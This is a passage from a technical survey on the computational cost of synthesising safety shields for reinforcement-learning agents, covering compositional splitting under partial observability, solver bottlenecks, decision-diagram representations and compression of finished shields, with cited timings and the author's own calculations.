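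Many sets never occur in practice, and an online shield can skip most of the others. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) builds only the sets that the agent can reach within a fixed number of steps, so its shield covers only those steps.

### Splitting a map when the position is uncertain

Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu measured the effect of splitting in *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (September 2025). Their rules require the agent to avoid certain states and eventually reach a goal with probability one. They divided two kinds of maps into quadrants and two other kinds into 16 parts, one for each combination of the agent's quadrant and its opponent's.

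The experiments used Storm on a Xeon Platinum processor with 32 GB of memory and a time limit of 100,000 seconds, almost 28 hours. The table shows the largest whole problem solved in each domain and the problems that timed out. "States per part" is our reading of the paper's figure for the split version.

| Domain and board | States, whole | Time, whole | States per part | Time, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
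| Obstacle, 16 × 16 | 257 | 6,314 s | 101 | 1,504 s |
| Obstacle, 20 × 20 | 401 | Timeout | 145 | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, 10 × 10 | 1,201 | 816 s | 651 | 150 s |
| Refuel, 16 × 16 | 4,609 | Timeout | 1,235 | 860 s |
| Evade, 8 × 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 2,501 | 213 s |
| Evade, 10 × 10 | 16,391 | Timeout | 7,121 | 1,609 s |
| Evade, 16 × 16 | Timeout | Timeout | 14,501 | 9,601 s |
| Intercept, 10 × 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 4,705 | 450 s |
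| Intercept, 16 × 16 | 49,235 | Timeout | 10,032 | 4,601 s |

The number of states is a poor predictor of difficulty here. Synthesis failed for an Obstacle model with 401 states but succeeded for an Intercept model with 9,690. In Obstacle, the agent doesn't know exactly where it starts or whether a move will take it one cell or two, and it observes only whether it has reached a trap or the exit. In Intercept, the agent sees its surroundings and a central corridor, which probably keeps the sets of states it could be in much smaller (own inference).

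Each part of the 20 × 20 Obstacle map has 145 states and seems to consist of a 10 × 10 quadrant plus a border two cells wide, since 12² + 1 = 145. The four parts together have 580 states, more than the whole map, but they took 27 minutes, while the whole map was unfinished after almost 28 hours (own calculations). Splitting helps because it limits how many positions can occur together in one set.

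According to the paper, splitting can handle environments two orders of magnitude larger, but the reported state counts don't show an increase that large. In Intercept, for example, the largest model solved by splitting has about five times as many states as the largest solved whole (own calculation). The claim may refer to the number of belief supports, which the paper doesn't give.

Splitting a map may also create a safety problem at the borders. Carr and colleagues' published algorithm seems to treat exits towards the goal as targets without checking whether the neighbouring shield can keep the agent safe from there. An agent could then arrive in a cell where that shield permits no action (own observation). Their tests recorded no violations, however. During training, agents with split shields succeeded in 75% of runs, compared with 90% for agents with a whole shield, but both groups reached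 95% after training.

Sheng, Parker and Feng make this check in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023). They start with the room that contains the goal and compute its winning region. An exit from a neighbouring room counts as a target only if it leads into that region. The algorithm then works outwards, recomputing a room whenever that room gains new targets. With a one-hour limit and 64 GB of memory, synthesis on the whole model failed for models with 1,081, about 37,000 and about 1.2 million states, while the room-by-room version solved all three.

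This method can still reject safe states. In one example, a robot enters a second room at a cell from which it can't safely go further in. It can return to the first room and try again, and each attempt has a 20% chance of carrying it one cell past the unsafe-looking one, so it eventually succeeds with probability one. But the first room's shield can't include that entry cell as a target until the second room's shield accepts it, and the second room's shield depends on the first in the same way. Computing the shields separately therefore rejects the entry cell, even though computing them together accepts it.

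### Several agents that each see only a part

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) addresses multiple agents with hidden information. The agents can't communicate, and each sees only its surroundings and the rough direction of its target. The global shield tracks sets of possible joint states, and each agent's local shield tracks a set of possible states of the global shield.

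Their boards have 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 cells and two or three agents. One 4 × 4 board has nine obstacles and seven free cells. Three agents can occupy those cells in 210 ways, which gives about 10⁶³ sets of joint positions (own calculation). This figure excludes the sets of global shield states that the local shields also track. Most of the sets of joint positions presumably never occur, since the researchers did obtain shields. They report no synthesis times.

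On this board, the more permissive of the two shields prevented all collisions between agents that moved at random. But when the agents could see only one cell in each direction, 41% of runs reached a point where the shield could not offer a safe action. With a view of two cells, this fell to 2%. The more cautious shield could always offer an action, but it mostly made the agents stand still, and all the agents reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

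### Did building the model fail, or solving it?

The undivided computations failed at quite different sizes:

| Study | Smallest failure reported | Limit | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, 2021 | More than two agents on a grid map | Not reported | Not reported |
| Sheng and colleagues, 2023 | 1,081 states, with position and battery level uncertain | 1 hour | Solving |
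| Brorholt and colleagues, 2024 | Three cars, about 162 million states (own estimate) | Stopped after 12 hours | Probably building |
| Carr and colleagues, 2025 | 401 states, with position uncertain | 100,000 seconds | Solving |

When synthesis failed on models with hidden information, it usually failed during solving. A model with 401 states takes almost no time to build, and Sheng and colleagues list 18 million transitions for their largest model, so they must have built it before the solver timed out. Both studies used the same solving method, published in 2021, so their timeouts partly reflect the limits of one algorithm.

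The 16 × 16 Evade model is the exception, because the table gives a timeout even for its state count. The smaller Evade models suggest that it has between 100,000 and 220,000 states (own estimate). Storm can normally build a model of that size quickly, so the entry may only mean that the run produced no result.

Brorholt and colleagues don't say which stage stalled for the three cars. The program was probably still building the game (own inference), because the progress figure was 3%. A program can report a percentage while it computes the transitions of a known number of states, but not while it computes a winning region, because the number of rounds needed isn't known in advance.

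The times only partly support this. The smaller joint game took about as long as one would expect from the split version, given its extra states and actions. At the same speed, the larger game would have taken about 21 hours, but its progress of 3% after 12 hours suggests a total of more than 400 hours (own calculations). Either the progress figure did not rise evenly, or each state took far longer to process in the larger game.

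## Is solving or storing the game the bottleneck?

Solving the game probably takes most of the time in some case studies and less than 1% in others, where finding the transitions takes nearly all of it. Storage has mattered less so far. None of the studies covered here reports a finished shield too large to store, although a plain table for 10^12 states and four actions would take at least 500 GB. Most papers give only the total synthesis time, so readers have to estimate which stage was slow.

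### Four stages in one reported time

Synthesis has up to four stages: building the model, finding the transitions, solving the game and saving the permitted actions, sometimes in compressed form.

The time needed to find transitions depends on the number of cells and actions and on how long each simulation or reachability computation takes. Solving time depends on the number of edges and, in some programs, on how many rounds the computation takes. A faster algorithm for one of these stages may therefore barely reduce the total time.

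*Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026) is one of the few papers that report solving time separately from the time for other steps. It covers games in which the agent cannot observe the full state. Across four families of test problems, solving the game took between 37.0% and 44.0% of the total time. Working out which states the agent might be in took 47.6% for a family of robot problems, whose models have much larger transition relations than the others, but only 7.6% for a family of drone problems. The remaining steps took about half of the total time for the drone problems (own calculation).

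The differences are even larger in *Generating and Solving Symbolic Parity Games* (2014), which covers parity games, a more general type of game that can also express goals such as "this must happen again and again". For the board game Connect Four, most of the time and memory went into solving the game, but for another model most went into generating it.

### Eight timings for the bouncing ball

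The 2023 grid study by Brorholt and colleagues gives only total times, but its bouncing-ball experiment has enough of them to separate sampling from everything else. The researchers ran the synthesis on two grids with n = 2, 4, 8 and 16 sample points per dimension. The ball has two dimensions, so the program runs n² simulations per cell and action. If nothing else depends on n, the total should follow

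time = a + b · n²,

where b · n² is the time for sampling and a is the time for all other work. The table compares the measured times with the best fit (own least-squares calculation).

| n | 0.9 million cells, measured | Fitted | 3.6 million cells, measured | Fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 s | 109 s | 1,009 s | 1,035 s |
| 4 | 134 s | 136 s | 1,140 s | 1,147 s |
| 8 | 242 s | 241 s | 1,641 s | 1,598 s |
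| 16 | 663 s | 663 s | 3,392 s | 3,402 s |

The fit is within 3% of all eight times. For the smaller grid, a is about 100 seconds and b about 2.2 seconds, and for the larger grid they are about 997 and 9.4 seconds. A line through only the first and last measurements gives almost the same values, 101 and 2.2 for the smaller grid and 971 and 9.5 for the larger.

The larger grid has four times as many cells, and b grew 4.3-fold, as expected for sampling. A single simulation takes 1.2 to 1.3 microseconds on both grids (own calculation), which also suggests that b measures simulation. The other work grew more, by a factor of 9.6 to 9.9.

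With n = 4 on the larger grid, sampling takes about 150 of the 1,140 seconds, or 13%. It takes more than half the time only with 11 or more points per dimension (own calculations). The rest of the time includes solving, but may also include setting up the grid, managing memory and saving the result.

Using reachability analysis instead of sampling took 41 hours on the same grid. If the other work again took about 17 minutes, it made up less than 1% of the total (own estimate). Solving can therefore take the largest share of the time or a negligible one for the same ball on the same grid, depending on how the program finds the transitions.

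### Why the other work grew tenfold

A linear-time solver should take about four times as long on four times as many cells. One possible reason for the tenfold increase is that the program sweeps the whole grid in every round, even though only a few cells have changed.

Suppose a corridor has 1,000 cells and a hole at the right-hand end, and wind pushes the agent one cell to the right at every step, whatever the agent does. The first sweep marks the last cell as losing, the second marks the one before it, and so on. The program needs 1,000 sweeps of 1,000 cells each, or a million checks, to mark the whole corridor as losing. With twice as many cells, it would need four million checks (own example).

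The faster backward algorithm from the first section avoids this. It keeps a worklist of newly found losing states and checks only their predecessors. In the corridor, it adds each cell to the list once, so about 1,000 steps are enough.

The algorithm by Cano and colleagues for limits on speed and acceleration works in this way. It terminates because it can remove each action from each stored sequence of positions at most once. However, a worklist requires each state's predecessors, while sampling finds only successors. The program must therefore store the links in reverse as well, which takes extra memory (own inference).

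In two dimensions, halving the width of the cells gives four times as many cells. If it also doubled the number of sweeps, the work would grow eightfold, which is close to the measured increase. The ball needs many sweeps. Once it can no longer rise to 4 metres, it is bound to stop, because hits have no effect below that height. But even if it loses 15% of its speed at every bounce, it keeps bouncing for about 10 seconds, and working backwards through those 10 seconds takes about 100 sweeps (own calculation).

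That number comes from the physics and would be similar on both grids. But the grid also gives the environment player a small advantage at each step, and this advantage is smaller with smaller cells. Cells near the edge of the winning region may therefore take more rounds to be identified as losing (own inference). The 2023 paper gives the equation for the winning region but not the procedure for solving it, so the program may not have used sweeps.

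Another possible explanation is that a larger grid no longer fits in the processor's fast cache, which slows down memory access. The power converter from the same study is a good test of this, because its largest grid has almost twice as many cells as the ball's. Assuming three sampled dimensions, a fit of a + b · n³ gives 22, 109 and 439 seconds of other work for grids of 0.31, 1.7 and 7.0 million cells. That is 60 to 75 seconds per million cells on all three grids, so the growth is close to linear (own calculations).

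If memory were the main problem, it should have slowed the converter too. Extra rounds are therefore a more likely cause of the ball's slowdown, although the converter fit uses only three timings per grid (own inference). Counting the rounds on both ball grids would settle the question.

The increase was still harmless at this size. With linear growth, the 19-minute synthesis would have taken about 9 minutes. But if the same trends held on a grid with 14 million cells, sampling would take 11 minutes and the other work almost three hours (own extrapolation).

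Synthesis time can also grow nearly linearly with probabilistic shields. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2026) computed shields for icy boards with holes, on which the agent sometimes slips. The average time rose from 0.15 seconds for 5 × 5 boards to 15.4 seconds for 50 × 50 boards, so 100 times as many cells took 103 times as long. The larger boards took about 6 milliseconds per cell, while the paper's largest highway shield took 0.2 milliseconds per table entry (own calculations). The difference may arise because the icy boards require exact probabilities over an unlimited horizon, whereas the highway shield permits no risk (own inference).

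### Working with sets of states

The program has so far handled states one at a time, but a binary decision diagram represents a whole set of them. It encodes each state as a row of bits and describes the set with a chart of yes-or-no questions about those bits, storing identical parts only once. Forty bits can encode about 10^12 states. Half of these states have 0 as their first bit, and the diagram for that half contains a single question. A randomly chosen set of the same size would need billions of questions (own example).

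The order of the questions also matters. Suppose the diagram describes a system in which every state leads only to itself. With 20 bits per state, it must check that each bit of the next state matches the same bit of the current one. The diagram needs about 60 questions if it tests matching bits in pairs, but more than three million if it tests all the bits of the current state first (own example).

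Decision diagrams can take far less space than explicit tables for systems with a suitable structure. Gruber, Kim and Arcak (2017), in *Sparsity-Sensitive Finite Abstraction*, computed a permissive safety controller for a traffic network with 12 continuous variables in two and a half minutes. The controller took 0.9 MB as a decision diagram, compared with 1.2 TB as an explicit table.

They first had to compute the transitions, which they describe as a key bottleneck for systems with many dimensions. At the time, synthesis tools were typically limited to about six dimensions. The usual algorithm goes through every combination of cells in all dimensions. Theirs handles each variable separately and considers only the variables and inputs that influence it. With k variables, at most g intervals each and at most d influences on any one variable, this takes on the order of k · gᵈ steps. For 12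 variables with 10 intervals and 4 influences each, that is 120,000 steps instead of 10^12 combinations (my own example, ignoring control inputs).

The method produces the same abstraction as the slow algorithm. It suits road networks because the traffic on one road depends directly on only a few others. It saves nothing if every variable influences every other, and indirect influences can also count. In continuous time, for example, a vehicle's acceleration affects its position through its speed.

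Connect Four shows how poorly the number of states predicts the cost of a symbolic computation. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, used decision diagrams to count the positions on boards of many sizes:

| Board (columns × rows) | Positions | Largest number of diagram nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 13 | 61.0 billion | 13.0 million | 9 min |
| 4 × 10 | 67.9 billion | 29.9 million | 19 min |
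| 6 × 6 | 69.2 billion | 61.6 million | 23 min |
| 5 × 7 | 14.2 billion | 25.6 million | 25 min |

The first three boards have almost the same number of positions, but the 6 × 6 board needed nearly five times as many nodes as the 3 × 13 board. The 5 × 7 board has a fifth as many positions as the 6 × 6 board but took slightly longer, perhaps because that run had half as much memory.

Böck also solved the standard board of 7 columns and 6 rows, which has about 4.5 × 10^12 positions. None of the tools in the 2014 comparison had managed this. The computation took 47 hours on one core of an AMD Ryzen 5950X with 128 GB of memory. The resulting table of wins, draws and losses takes up 89.6 GB, or about 0.16 bits per position (own calculation). With the standard encoding of positions as bits, 128 GB was not enough to solve the game. A more compact encoding reduced the diagram for all positions from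 95 million to 60 million nodes.

Avoiding defeat in Connect Four is a safety game, so computers can solve some safety games with more than 10^12 states without splitting them into parts. But Connect Four ends after at most 42 moves and no position can recur, so a single pass from the last move to the first is enough. A shield for an agent that runs indefinitely may need many passes, and the diagrams can grow during each one (own inference).

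Other comparisons of symbolic methods have mixed results. *A Comparison of BDD-Based Parity Game Solvers* (2018) set a memory limit of 15 GB per run, but all four symbolic solvers stayed well below 500 MB. In *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017), the diagrams grew so fast with the range of the integer variables that a symbolic method quickly went from performing well to timing out. Symbolic methods might therefore let the shield tool Tempest, which still stores every state individually, handle much larger models, but we can't predict which ones from the number of states alone.

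### How much room a shield needs

An uncompressed shield needs at least one bit for each state-action pair. For 10^12 states and four actions, that is 4 × 10^12 bits, or 500 GB. A probabilistic shield that stores each risk as an eight-byte number would need 32 TB (own calculations). The Pac-Man researchers checked their model piece by piece, so they never had to hold a model of this size in memory.

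Published grids are far below this size. The ball's shield, with 3.6 million cells and two actions, takes 0.9 MB. The graph needed to solve the game can take up to 460 MB, about 500 times as much, if each action leads to as many as 16 cells and each link takes four bytes (own calculations). A computer is therefore more likely to run out of memory while solving the game than while storing the result. A program can instead recompute transitions as needed, which saves memory but takes more time.

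In the vehicle experiments by Cano and colleagues, the baseline method used 4.7 GB of memory in one test that took 53 seconds. If memory use kept rising at this rate, it could become a problem after about three minutes, when it would reach 16 GB (own extrapolation), but the 60-second time limit ended slow runs before then.

### Compressing the finished shield

Neighbouring cells often permit the same actions, so a shield usually does not need a separate entry for each cell. Uppaal Coshy, the 2025 tool by Brorholt and colleagues, includes a program that merges cells into larger boxes. It starts with one cell and extends it in one dimension after another, as long as all the cells in the box permit the same actions. The box must not overlap a finished one, and the rest of any region it cuts into must still be rectangular. The compressed shield permits exactly the same actions as the original.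 The program does not search for the smallest shield, so a smaller one may exist.

Rieder and colleagues compress shields into decision trees, which determine the permitted actions through a series of tests on the state. They used a laptop with an Intel Core i7-11800H and 32 GB of memory. We calculated the reduction factors in the table ourselves.

| Source | Shield | Original size | Compressed size | Reduction | Synthesis | Compression |
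|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2025 | Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 cells | 2,972 regions | 481-fold | 218 s | 53 s |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2025 | DC-DC converter | 136,800 cells | 571 regions | 240-fold | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2025 | Random walk | 40,000 cells | 60 regions | 667-fold | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2025 | Water tank | 168 cells | 24 regions | 7-fold | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |
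| Rieder and colleagues, 2026 | Highway, three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 entries | 555 nodes | 418-fold | 50 s | Not reported |
| Rieder and colleagues, 2026 | Highway, three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 entries | 18 nodes | 464-fold | Not reported | Not reported |
| Rieder and colleagues, 2026 | Highway, two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 entries | 113 nodes | 31-fold | Not reported | Not reported |
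| Rieder and colleagues, 2026 | Taxiing aircraft, two versions | 1,105 and 1,107 entries | 39 and 37 nodes | 28-fold and 30-fold | Not reported | Not reported |

The saving in bytes can be much smaller than these factors. The ball's shield takes about 360 KB as a table of single bits, the most compact kind of table. A tree with 2,972 end points has almost 6,000 nodes and takes about 95 KB at 16 bytes per node, so the saving is about fourfold (own calculation). That can still matter for the small embedded devices that Brorholt and colleagues have in mind. But compression starts only after synthesis has finished, so it doesn't reduce the memory needed to solve the game.

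Rieder and colleagues aim to make shields understandable rather than to save space. Their decision trees can test quantities chosen by a person, such as the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. Since a single tree can still be too large to read, they also split the explanation into levels. For the largest highway shield, a tree with 57 nodes classifies the danger of a situation, and a second tree, averaging 45 nodes, shows which actions the shield permits there.

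A small decision tree may not exist without suitable questions. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial on the program behind Tempest, describes a policy for a fruit-picking game whose tree has 15 layers by default. The policy's choices depend on which type of fruit is most plentiful, which the standard questions don't capture. The policy also chooses arbitrarily between equally good actions, so it is harder to compress. After the researchers added questions about the most plentiful fruit, a search found a policy with a small tree within a minute.

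That search could choose among policies, but a given game has only one maximally permissive shield. A smaller tree for the same questions may therefore require giving up permitted actions. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) describes a technique that shrinks the tree this way, keeping only one permitted action in each state. The result is still safe, but a learning agent using it as a shield would have no choice of actions (own inference).
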